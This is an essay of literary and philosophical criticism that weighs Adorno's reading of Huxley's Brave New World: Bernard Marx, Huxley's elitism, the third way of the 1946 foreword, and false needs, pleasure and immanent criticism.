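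His other example is a dance tune. In the fifth chapter, couples in a London nightclub dance to a song that begins "Bottle of mine, it's you I've always wanted!" The singer goes on to ask why he was ever decanted. Huxley is parodying the sentimental hits of the 1920s, with the bottle in place of the old home and the mother. The joke is grim because the singer longs for the container in which technicians fixed his caste. Adorno admires the parody but uses it against Huxley. He says Huxley recognizes exactly what is false in mass-produced homesickness, then becomes its spokesman by longing for an age of families and individuals that was no more innocent than the bottle.

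### Bernard Marx

For Adorno, the novel's real social critic is Bernard. Adorno notices that Huxley never disputes what Bernard sees, but explains it away as a product of Bernard's own defects. Bernard is eight centimetres too short for an Alpha, and people say that someone put alcohol into his blood-surrogate by mistake. Huxley treats his insight as a symptom of an inferiority complex, and also makes him a snob and a coward. When the riot over soma puts his friends in danger, Bernard runs forward to help, thinks better of it, feels ashamed, steps forward and stops again.

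Adorno connects this with a conservative habit, which he traces back to Hegel, of exposing anyone who wants to change society as a damaged product of it. He compares Bernard to Gregers Werle in Ibsen's *The Wild Duck*, who insists on telling a family the truth and so brings about a girl's death. He admits that Gregers does harm and that Bernard is vain. But a critic's faults do not make the criticism false, and Adorno thinks a just observer would draw from those faults "additional strength for indignation" at the society that produced them.

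Adorno also calls Bernard "a skeptically compassionate caricature of a Jew". The novel never says Bernard is Jewish, and Hingley supposes Adorno inferred this from his surname. She thinks Adorno was reading the character through his own experience as an émigré, and that "compassionate" is generous given the antisemitic remarks in Huxley's non-fiction.

Adorno leaves out Bernard's friend Helmholtz Watson, the obvious counterexample to the idea that the novel reduces all dissent to a grievance. Helmholtz is tall, handsome and successful, and becomes dissatisfied because he is too able for the slogans he writes. He joins the riot on John's side without hesitating, and when Mond exiles him he asks for an island with a bad climate because he thinks it will help him write. But Helmholtz's "mental excess", as Huxley calls it, is as much an accident of make-up as Bernard's height. No lower-caste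 worker in the story becomes a critic because of their work or their treatment by the state. Adorno is right about that, though he relies on Bernard, who is the weaker evidence for it.

### Huxley's elite

Adorno could have made a more damaging case from Huxley's journalism. Simanovsky (2026), in *Между дистопией и утопией* ("Between Dystopia and Utopia"), quotes a 1927 magazine article in which Huxley looked forward to a society that practises eugenics, educates different types of children differently, ranks people by mental ability and lets the best rule. This proposal starts from human diversity, which Huxley used in 1958 to defend freedom. Diversity alone is evidently not enough to justify freedom, since a planner can also respect it by sorting people into castes.

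In the early 1930s Huxley wanted to encourage "normal and supernormal" people to have large families and to stop "half-wits" from having children. He believed that suggestible people support dictators, so he recommended eugenics to protect democracy. Simanovsky thinks that the novel parodies ideas Huxley was promoting elsewhere, and that he saw further in his fiction than in his journalism. This is plausible, and it explains why the book's caste system is so detailed.

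In 1958 Huxley still worried that average intelligence was falling, although Americans' scores on intelligence tests were rising. Hingley reads him as opposing state control except over births, and calls this exception arguably totalitarian. Huxley is more hesitant than this reading suggests. He writes that birth control depends on the co-operation of an entire people, asks how anyone could persuade those who do not want it, and describes inherited illness as an ethical dilemma without proposing a law. But he also describes some people as "inferior" stock, which is hard to reconcile with his respect for uniqueness.

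This evidence shows that the individual Huxley cared about was for a long time a member of a gifted minority, but not that Huxley was nostalgic. An elite selected by science is a plan for the future, and little in the novel makes the past attractive. During a religious ceremony on the reservation, villagers whip a young man until he collapses. The only family shown closely consists of John, his drunken mother and her lover, whom John tries to kill. Adorno concedes that Huxley took pains to make this world "insane in its own way", but says that reactionary elements got in anyway. As evidence he cites the novel's joke that Freud was the first to reveal "the appalling dangers of family life". Adorno replies that Freud was right, but John's childhood suggests that Huxley knew this too.

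Huxley's politics had also changed well before Adorno wrote. Simanovsky dates the change to 1934, when Huxley attended a rally of the British Union of Fascists in London and saw its stewards beat hecklers under the spotlights. He soon joined a mass pacifist movement. When a magazine asked writers in 1937 to take sides in the Spanish Civil War, he favoured the Republic and especially its anarchists, because he thought anarchism was more likely to bring desirable change than a centralised, dictatorial communism.

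### The third way

In the 1946 foreword, Huxley says the most serious defect of *Brave New World* is that the Savage has only two alternatives, an insane life in the World State or a primitive life in the village that is hardly less abnormal. He says that if he rewrote the book, he would add a third, a community of exiles and refugees on the reservation. Its economy would be decentralised and follow Henry George, who wanted to tax land values for public benefit. Its politics would be co-operative, in the manner of the anarchist Peter Kropotkin. Science would serve people, and religion would be an intelligent search for what he calls man's Final End.

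Adorno had read this and still ended his essay by accusing Huxley of a false choice. He had drafted much of the argument in 1942, and may have added his remarks on the foreword without reconsidering the rest. He could also say that he was judging the novel, which Huxley had left unchanged.

Huxley and Adorno also had different choices in mind. Huxley regretted having set the World State against a primitive village, while Adorno complains that Huxley set it against the individual of the liberal past. Adorno also expects the World State to break open from within, not through elements "brought in from the outside". A settlement of refugees on a reservation would be outside in this sense, because it would leave the hatcheries running. Its religion would also rank happiness below the Final End, a ranking Adorno rejected on separate grounds.

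These reasons would justify criticising Huxley's third way, but not leaving it out, as Adorno's essay does. The common revenue from land and co-operative production that Huxley proposed would change who owns what, and Adorno says that this is what matters.

Huxley later wrote the book he had described, *Island* (1962). The people of Pala, an imaginary island in the Indian Ocean, live in co-operatives and limit their industry. Each family belongs to a club of about twenty couples, and a child who is unhappy at home can move in with another couple in the club. This kind of family is not a return to the past. But the Palanese also condition their babies to be friendly by stroking them while they meet people and animals, and many couples have a third child by a gifted sperm donor. Huxley had come to think that both techniques could serve free individuals in the right society, which is close to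 Adorno's view of technology. At the end of the novel, a neighbouring dictator's troops take over the island, whose oil foreign companies want. Huxley wrote this ending after Adorno first published his essay, but it supports Adorno's doubt that a good community can last while the world around it stays the same.

Two critics have called Adorno's reading reductive. Hingley reports that Andrzej Gąsiorek argued in 2016 that Adorno neutralises the complexities of Huxley's argument. She gives this some credence, because Adorno worked from small snapshots of a writer who changed his mind on many subjects. The complaint is fair with regard to Huxley's career, but less so for the 1932 novel, which Huxley himself said has no third option. Robert S. Baker wrote in 2001 that Adorno saw in Huxley only excessive pessimism joined to religious transcendence, and missed how many ideas of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*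 Huxley had anticipated in the 1930s. Baker's point makes it harder to see Huxley as merely mourning the past, though anticipating a diagnosis does not answer an objection about its cause.

### Adorno's own individual

Adorno is open to a similar charge. He opens *Minima Moralia*, the book of short reflections he wrote in American exile and published in 1951, by defending its reliance on one person's experience. When a whole society is set on eliminating difference, he says, some of the force for liberation may have withdrawn for a time into the individual. Hingley takes this as evidence that he needed the kind of individual he criticised. For both men, she argues, the individual is a self-aware person from the ruling classes, and Adorno explains neither how such a person decays into a husk nor how anyone escapes that condition.

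The charge is largely right, but Adorno understands the individual differently. In a section of *Minima Moralia* called "Monad", he says that the individual took shape in the urban market and remains a product of society even when opposing it. He names Huxley and the philosopher Karl Jaspers among the individualists who condemn people for their emptiness and weakness without criticising the social order that made them so. He also doubts that self-reliance protects anyone. He thinks people who know only their own "naked, prowling interest" are the first to give in when organisation and terror reach them.

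Huxley, then, treats individuality as a fact of nature that good institutions can shelter, while Adorno treats it as a historical achievement that is disappearing. Adorno thinks what remains of it can still be used to criticise society, but not as the model for a better one. His position is more consistent than Hingley allows, since he can rely on individuality for criticism without thinking that it will last. But it also leaves him with less to recommend. He ends the Huxley essay with his own alternative, that society will either come to determine itself or bring about a catastrophe, and does not say who would begin the move to self-determination or how. When he did give practical advice, in the 1966 radio talk "Education after Auschwitz", he asked for an education that would strengthen people's power to reflect, to decide for themselves and to refuse to go along. Huxley had asked schools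 for much the same thing eight years earlier.

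## Happiness, culture and human needs

The longest argument in *Brave New World* takes place in Mustapha Mond's study after the riot over soma. John asks why the State bans *Othello*. Mond agrees that the play is better than the feelies, but explains that "you can't make tragedies without social instability". A tragedy needs someone who badly wants what he cannot have, and the citizens of the World State want only what they can get. Mond also restricts science, because any discovery may upset the social order. He was a promising young physicist who gave up research to become a Controller.

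Mustapha Mond's best argument is historical. He says that truth and beauty were no use to people when anthrax bombs were going off around them in the Nine Years' War, and that the survivors were ready to let the State control even their appetites in return for a quiet life. He also makes a moral case for soma, which he calls "Christianity without tears". People once needed years of hard training to become patient and forgive their enemies, he says, and now they need only two or three tablets. Anyone who values virtue for its effects on other people will find that hard to answer.

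John replies with a story from the reservation. Young men who wanted to marry the girl of Mátsaki had to hoe her garden for a morning while magic flies and mosquitoes stung them, and the one who could stand it won her. Mond says that in civilised countries men can have girls without hoeing, and there are no mosquitoes. John objects that "Nothing costs enough here." His best argument is that courage, loyalty and love consist partly in what a person will endure for their sake, so a society that leaves nothing to endure removes them too. Mond offers him the Violent Passion Surrogate, a monthly flood of adrenaline with the effects of fear and rage but none of the inconveniences, and John says he likes the inconveniences.

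John wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond tells him that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, and adds the rights to grow old and ugly, to have syphilis and cancer, to go hungry and to catch typhoid. John claims them all. He should have refused, because his argument doesn't require typhoid, and a city can have both clean water and *Othello*. Mond wins the exchange by making him choose between comfort without freedom or poetry, and freedom and poetry with disease and hunger. Adorno's main complaint is that Huxley presents the same choice.

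### False happiness and true happiness

In *Aldous Huxley and Utopia* Adorno begins by crediting Huxley with seeing that people can be wrong about whether they are happy. The citizens of *Brave New World* keep repeating that everybody's happy now, and Huxley makes the phrase sound like an accusation. Both men are criticising false needs, which are wants that a social order implants in people and that help to sustain it. A clothing firm, for example, might persuade office workers that last year's coat disgraces them and then sell them a new one. The workers feel real relief, but from a discomfort the firm created. Adorno thinks that merely rejecting this kind of happiness is subversive.

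Adorno thinks Huxley draws a bad inference from Lenina's contentment. Huxley measures it by the standards of traditional culture, finds it worthless, and concludes that happiness as such is worthless. Adorno writes that Huxley's anger at false happiness "sacrifices the idea of true happiness as well".

Huxley's other writings do not fit this description. Hingley points out that in the essay "Pleasures" he put the word in inverted commas to separate organised amusement from real pleasure, and elsewhere he regretted the loss of the maypole and the folk song. Laura Frost (2013), in *The Problem with Pleasure*, places him among writers who distrusted easy entertainment and looked for harder, less direct ways to delight. So Huxley had an idea of true pleasure, but it is almost absent from the novel, where the main alternative to soma is John's whipping of himself.

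Adorno says the novel's cult of suffering has become "an absurd end in itself". Christianity could justify suffering because it promised salvation in return. Huxley was too modern to make that promise in 1932, so John's pain leads to nothing. Adorno also notes that when John defends living dangerously, he uses a phrase of Nietzsche's that made a perfect slogan for Mussolini.

Adorno's best evidence is a story John tells on the reservation. John once stood against a cliff with his arms stretched out in the burning sun, to find out what crucifixion was like. When Bernard asks why, John says he felt he ought to, and adds that he was unhappy. Adorno focuses on the second reason. If John suffers because it helps with unhappiness, he is using suffering as a medicine, and he cannot object to someone who recommends a better one. Adorno then has Bernard argue that soma would be more reasonable, but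 in the novel Bernard first thinks John's method a funny way to cure unhappiness, then decides that it makes some sense and is better than taking soma. The argument still holds despite this mistake, but it counts against John more than Huxley. Huxley did not regard whipping as wise, and in the 1946 foreword he says that he often let John speak more rationally than his upbringing, in a religion "half fertility cult and half Penitente ferocity", would warrant.

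### Romeo, Juliet and chewing gum

Adorno finds Huxley's own creed in another scene, where Mond reads a paper called "A New Theory of Biology" and forbids its publication. Mond fears it might lead the higher castes to believe that the purpose of life is "some intensification and refinement of consciousness, some enlargement of knowledge", rather than well-being. He thinks this may well be true, and reflects what fun it would be not to have to think about happiness.

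Adorno objects that this ideal cuts the mind off from material life. People can devote themselves to refining their consciousness only if others grow their food, so treating the mind as a separate and higher realm makes that division of labour look eternal. He adds that even the most escapist dream contains a wish to change material reality. This is too sweeping, since it is hard to find such a wish in Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The claim works much better for literature, including his own example, *Romeo and Juliet*.

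At dawn after their wedding night, Juliet tells Romeo that the bird they hear is the nightingale, not the lark, because she wants him to stay in bed. Adorno says the line is inseparable from sex, so a reader who admires its spiritual beauty without hearing the desire in it misses what makes it beautiful. He thinks spiritual beauty without desire is as meaningless as the World State's sex, which has no spiritual side. John takes Huxley's mistake of separating the two to an extreme, since he worships Lenina in Juliet's language and is horrified when she undresses.

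Adorno supports the argument with a long quotation from Horkheimer, who says that material needs come first because meeting them for everyone would require a just society. Demanding ideal things in isolation, he says, "leads to real nonsense". Horkheimer then discusses chewing gum. According to Hingley, he is referring to an essay in which Huxley blamed such products for distracting people from reflection. Horkheimer finds it ridiculous to complain that gum makes people less inclined to metaphysics: "It is not that chewing gum undermines metaphysics but that it is metaphysics." He means that gum reconciles people to bad conditions, as consoling philosophies used to, and that the Wrigley company's profits and its palace in Chicago depend on this. Horkheimer thinks mass culture deserves criticism because people "get too little and what they get is bad", not because it makes them too comfortable.

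The World State looks like a counterexample to Horkheimer, since it has met everyone's material needs but is unjust. He could reply that it has not met them, because he speaks of the best possible living conditions for all, and the hatchery stunts Epsilons' brains by depriving them of oxygen before birth. But this reply works only if an Epsilon needs a normal brain whether or not he feels the lack of one.

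### Whether culture needs unhappiness

Mond's claim about tragedy still stands, and Adorno quotes Marcuse in partial support of it. Marcuse argues that culture depends on longing, pain and hope, that is, on what people do not have, and therefore "exists on the basis of unhappiness". Huxley gives Helmholtz a similar thought. Helmholtz laughs when John reads him *Romeo and Juliet*, but then reasons that Shakespeare wrote so well because he had so many painful things to get excited about.

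Adorno accepts this as a description of culture so far but denies that it has to be so. He disputes above all Huxley's conviction that progress requires infantile citizens and that technology requires death conditioning. The essay leaves open what would become of art in a happy society. Adorno (1942), in *Theses on Need*, had argued that a classless society promises the end of art, because it would abolish the tension between what is real and what is possible. He added that it also promises the beginning of art, as something useless that no longer serves exploiters. The claim about the end of art comes close to agreeing with Mond that *Othello* belongs to an unhappy world. Adorno left it out when he reused the surrounding passage against Huxley, although it would have made his position clearer. He does not expect general happiness to preserve the culture Huxley loved, but he thinks its loss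 would be a poor reason to keep people miserable.

### How needs would change

Adorno says that Huxley treats need as fixed and biological, and sets a separate sphere of "higher things" above it. Adorno himself holds that every need has a history, even hunger. In the theses he remarks that locusts would satisfy hunger as a natural drive, but a modern European needs food that does not disgust him, and his disgust has a long history.

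Adorno concludes that nobody can at present sort true needs from false ones. For example, a machinist who comes home exhausted might need the cinema to face the next day's shift. This need is true because he could not go on without some relief, but it is also false because his job created it and the film returns him to that job. Adorno allows that the cinema is as necessary as food and lodging to keep people working, but only in a world that raises them to be workers. If production satisfied people's needs without limit, "including precisely those" that the present system has created, he expects the needs themselves would change.

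The World State again seems to refute Adorno's claim that plenty changes needs, because it satisfies implanted needs without limit and they never change. His "Theses on Need" contains a reply that the essay lacks. Adorno argues there that contradictory needs will dissolve once "direct or indirect terror from above" no longer imposes them, whereas the World State imposes them on each new batch of children through conditioning. If he is right, plenty alone does not change needs, and the conditioning must also end.

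In the essay, Adorno argues that needs would change if production did, but he doesn't mention a revolution. His 1942 theses were clearer about how that change might happen. Where the theses have "class domination", the essay has "existing property relations" or "the present phase". A "revolutionary society" becomes an "emancipated" one, and the "classless society" becomes a "changed society". He dropped his remark that in a council democracy, a state run by elected workers' councils, not all the wheels would need to turn. He also dropped his prediction that most cinema and radio would close down. In 1942 he called it absurd that a free society would want Hedy Lamarr's bad acting or Campbell's bad soup. In the essay the actress is "Lametta", German for tinsel, and the soup has an invented brand. Different people translated the two texts, so differences in single words are weak evidence, but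 all the changes make the essay milder. Adorno may have been adapting to the West Germany of 1951, where talk of workers' councils would have sounded like support for the Soviet side in the Cold War.

The theses are more cautious than they sound. In *The Changeability of Needs, the Tenuous Perseverance of Love*, their translator, Dumbadze, calls them more a programme than the result of a finished investigation.

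### The right to call it trash

Adorno says that people will one day see that they do not need "the trash provided them by the culture industry". But if true and false needs look alike, it is unclear how he knows this. According to New Left Review, in June 1942 he had wanted to understand the difference between "genuine" and "false" needs historically, but by August he rejected any theory that started from that distinction. Nevasto (2019) describes the general problem in *The Concept of Need in the Thought of Theodor Adorno*. Because Adorno refuses to lay down first principles, he appears to have no means of appealing to needs at all.

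"Trash" is a judgement on the goods, not on the people who want them. In the theses, Adorno says that the so-called superficial needs are bad because they aim at a fulfilment that cheats them of fulfilment. The machinist wants to get away from work, and the film gives him two hours of people cheerfully chasing success. One can call that a bad film without ranking his wish for escape below a wish for Beethoven. Adorno also says that a Beethoven symphony under the celebrity conductor Toscanini is no better than the next entertainment film.

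Adorno also guards against the charge of bossiness. He opposes committees that classify needs, and jokes that they would hand out Gershwin records in place of part of the bread ration. Mond and the other Controllers are such a committee. Adorno would let people have what they want now, including trash, and expects them to lose interest in it.

The weak part of Adorno's argument is his expectation that free people will not want Lametta. He is not entitled to it, because later in the same essay he says that nobody can calculate how people will change. Instead of defending it, he jokes that the better the soups are, the more pleasant it will be to give her up. Hingley observes that both Adorno and Huxley trust their own taste to tell real pleasure from false, and Adorno seems to rely on nothing else here.

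### Sex and the Marquis de Sade

Adorno agrees with Huxley that the World State has spoiled sex. When promiscuity becomes a duty, he writes, pleasure is reduced to "the misery of 'fun'" and the satisfaction of having "had" someone. But he calls Huxley a puritan in spite of himself, who cannot distinguish sexual liberation from the debasement of sex. He suspects Huxley of believing that pleasure depends on breaking prohibitions, and replies that this could never justify a prohibition, because taboos exist to frustrate happiness. He thinks the old prohibition is still in force in the World State, because nobody there can abandon themselves to pleasure, and that the rigid order would dissolve if they could.

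Adorno defends Sade's principle that everyone has a right to everyone else, which he thinks would abolish domination. As evidence, he says that "All dictators have proscribed libertinage" and that Himmler's breeding scheme for the SS was its pious, patriotic opposite.

Huxley had already dealt with the evidence in the foreword that Adorno was criticising. He says that sexual freedom tends to grow as political and economic freedom shrinks, and that a dictator would do well to encourage it unless he needs soldiers and settlers, as Himmler did. Adorno had made a related observation himself, with Horkheimer, in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. They say that Germany's "neopagans" want to bring pleasure back, though in a mean and mutilated form, so dictators have not always been against pleasure.

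The principle also does not work as Adorno says. Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, describes the custom in the novel as a "compulsory exchange of sex". If everyone has a right to Lenina and she refuses, the right means nothing unless somebody enforces it, and whoever does so is a ruler. Sade's books support this, since a few libertines in them use and torture many victims. Adorno knew this. Bayford (2024), in *The Consumer Dystopia*, summarises his view, stated elsewhere, that Sade showed how purely calculating reason ends up reducing people to instruments. But in the Huxley essay Adorno uses Sade's formula and overlooks how Sade's characters practise it.

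### Lenina as an image of pleasure

Adorno thinks Huxley meant Lenina to be unerotic and failed. He says that her "artificial charm and cellophane shamelessness" are highly seductive, and that the World State would lose its horror if she were its true image. Hingley reports that Frost found this surprising, because one would expect Adorno to see Lenina as Huxley did, as a parody of commercial pleasure.

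Hingley goes much further, arguing that Adorno turns Lenina into a figure of genuine, collective pleasure, in which people escape their self-interested individuality by losing themselves in one another. She draws on *Minima Moralia*, where he connects utopia with "blind somatic pleasure", and on a 1963 essay on sexual taboos, where he calls "not to be yourself" a bit of sexual utopia. She concludes that Adorno would count John's loss of himself in the final orgy as a victory. She also finds it condescending that he uses women's bodies for his theory.

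The passages from other books show that Adorno valued self-abandonment, but the Huxley essay supports only a weaker reading. He says that Lenina is attractive and that her ease with convention hints at a new humanity. He does not say that her pleasures are real, and in the 1963 essay he calls sexual liberation in contemporary society a mere illusion. The novel doesn't support Hingley's reading either. After their first night together, Lenina asks Bernard whether he finds her too plump, like a seller worried about her goods. Calling John's orgy a victory ignores that it begins with him whipping a woman and ends in his suicide.

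### The problem of happy slaves

The hardest objection to Adorno is that if people are fully content, a critic of their society can appeal only to a private standard, which they can dismiss. Critics normally appeal to something that members of the society already feel, such as hunger, boredom or a sense of injustice. The philosopher Richard Rorty, following Raymond Geuss, called *Brave New World* the "nightmare which haunts the Frankfurt School", according to Robert S. Baker, whom Hingley quotes.

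Mond already makes this objection in the novel. When John protests that the citizens are degraded, Mond asks from what position. As happy, hard-working consumers they are perfect, and John can call them degraded only by choosing different postulates. Adorno thinks Huxley is helpless here because he accepts Mond's terms. If the choice is between Shakespeare and soma, the truth depends on which postulates one happens to start from.

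Adorno uses immanent criticism, which means judging a society or a book by its own claims and contradictions rather than by an outside standard. If a hospital boasts of short waiting times but leaves half its patients out of the count, one can criticise it without a theory of health. The World State claims that everyone is happy, so Adorno looks for someone who is not. After a feely called *Three Weeks in a Helicopter*, John tells Lenina that the film was base and ignoble, and she wonders why he has to go out of his way to spoil things. Adorno finds her reaction too defensive, and he thinks she suspects that her happiness is "not happiness even by its own definition". He adds that nobody needs Shakespeare to see what is wrong with the feelies, because they are presented as art but merely duplicate what the audience already has.

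Lenina's irritation is too slight to support so much interpretation. Huxley says she is genuinely astonished by John's remark, because she thought the film was lovely. She has also been hoping all evening that he will sleep with her, which is enough to explain her irritation.

The novel contains better evidence, which Adorno does not use. The film is about a man whose conditioning fails after a blow to the head, and who carries off a woman because he wants her and nobody else. The State forbids such passions and treats this one as madness, yet audiences flock to feel it, so their conditioning has evidently left them some appetite for it. Two chapters later, Lenina also wants one man and nobody else. When Fanny tells her there are millions of other men, Lenina says she has tried dozens and it was no good. She is so distracted at work that she forgets to give an embryo its injection, and the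 man it grows into will die of sleeping sickness at twenty-two. Lenina is unhappy by her society's definition of happiness, and she says so though she has never read Shakespeare. Mond's censorship is similar evidence, since a ruler confident that his subjects were content would not need to hide a biology paper from them.

Even so, Lenina is Huxley's invention, and he may have made her restless simply because a novel needs conflict. Her restlessness shows only that Huxley imagined perfect conditioning failing, not that real people would resist it. He also imagined it succeeding with Fanny, who never has doubts, so immanent criticism gives her no reason to question her own life. A critic could still point to the Epsilons, who are stunted so that she can live comfortably, but she was taught in her sleep not to mind about them.
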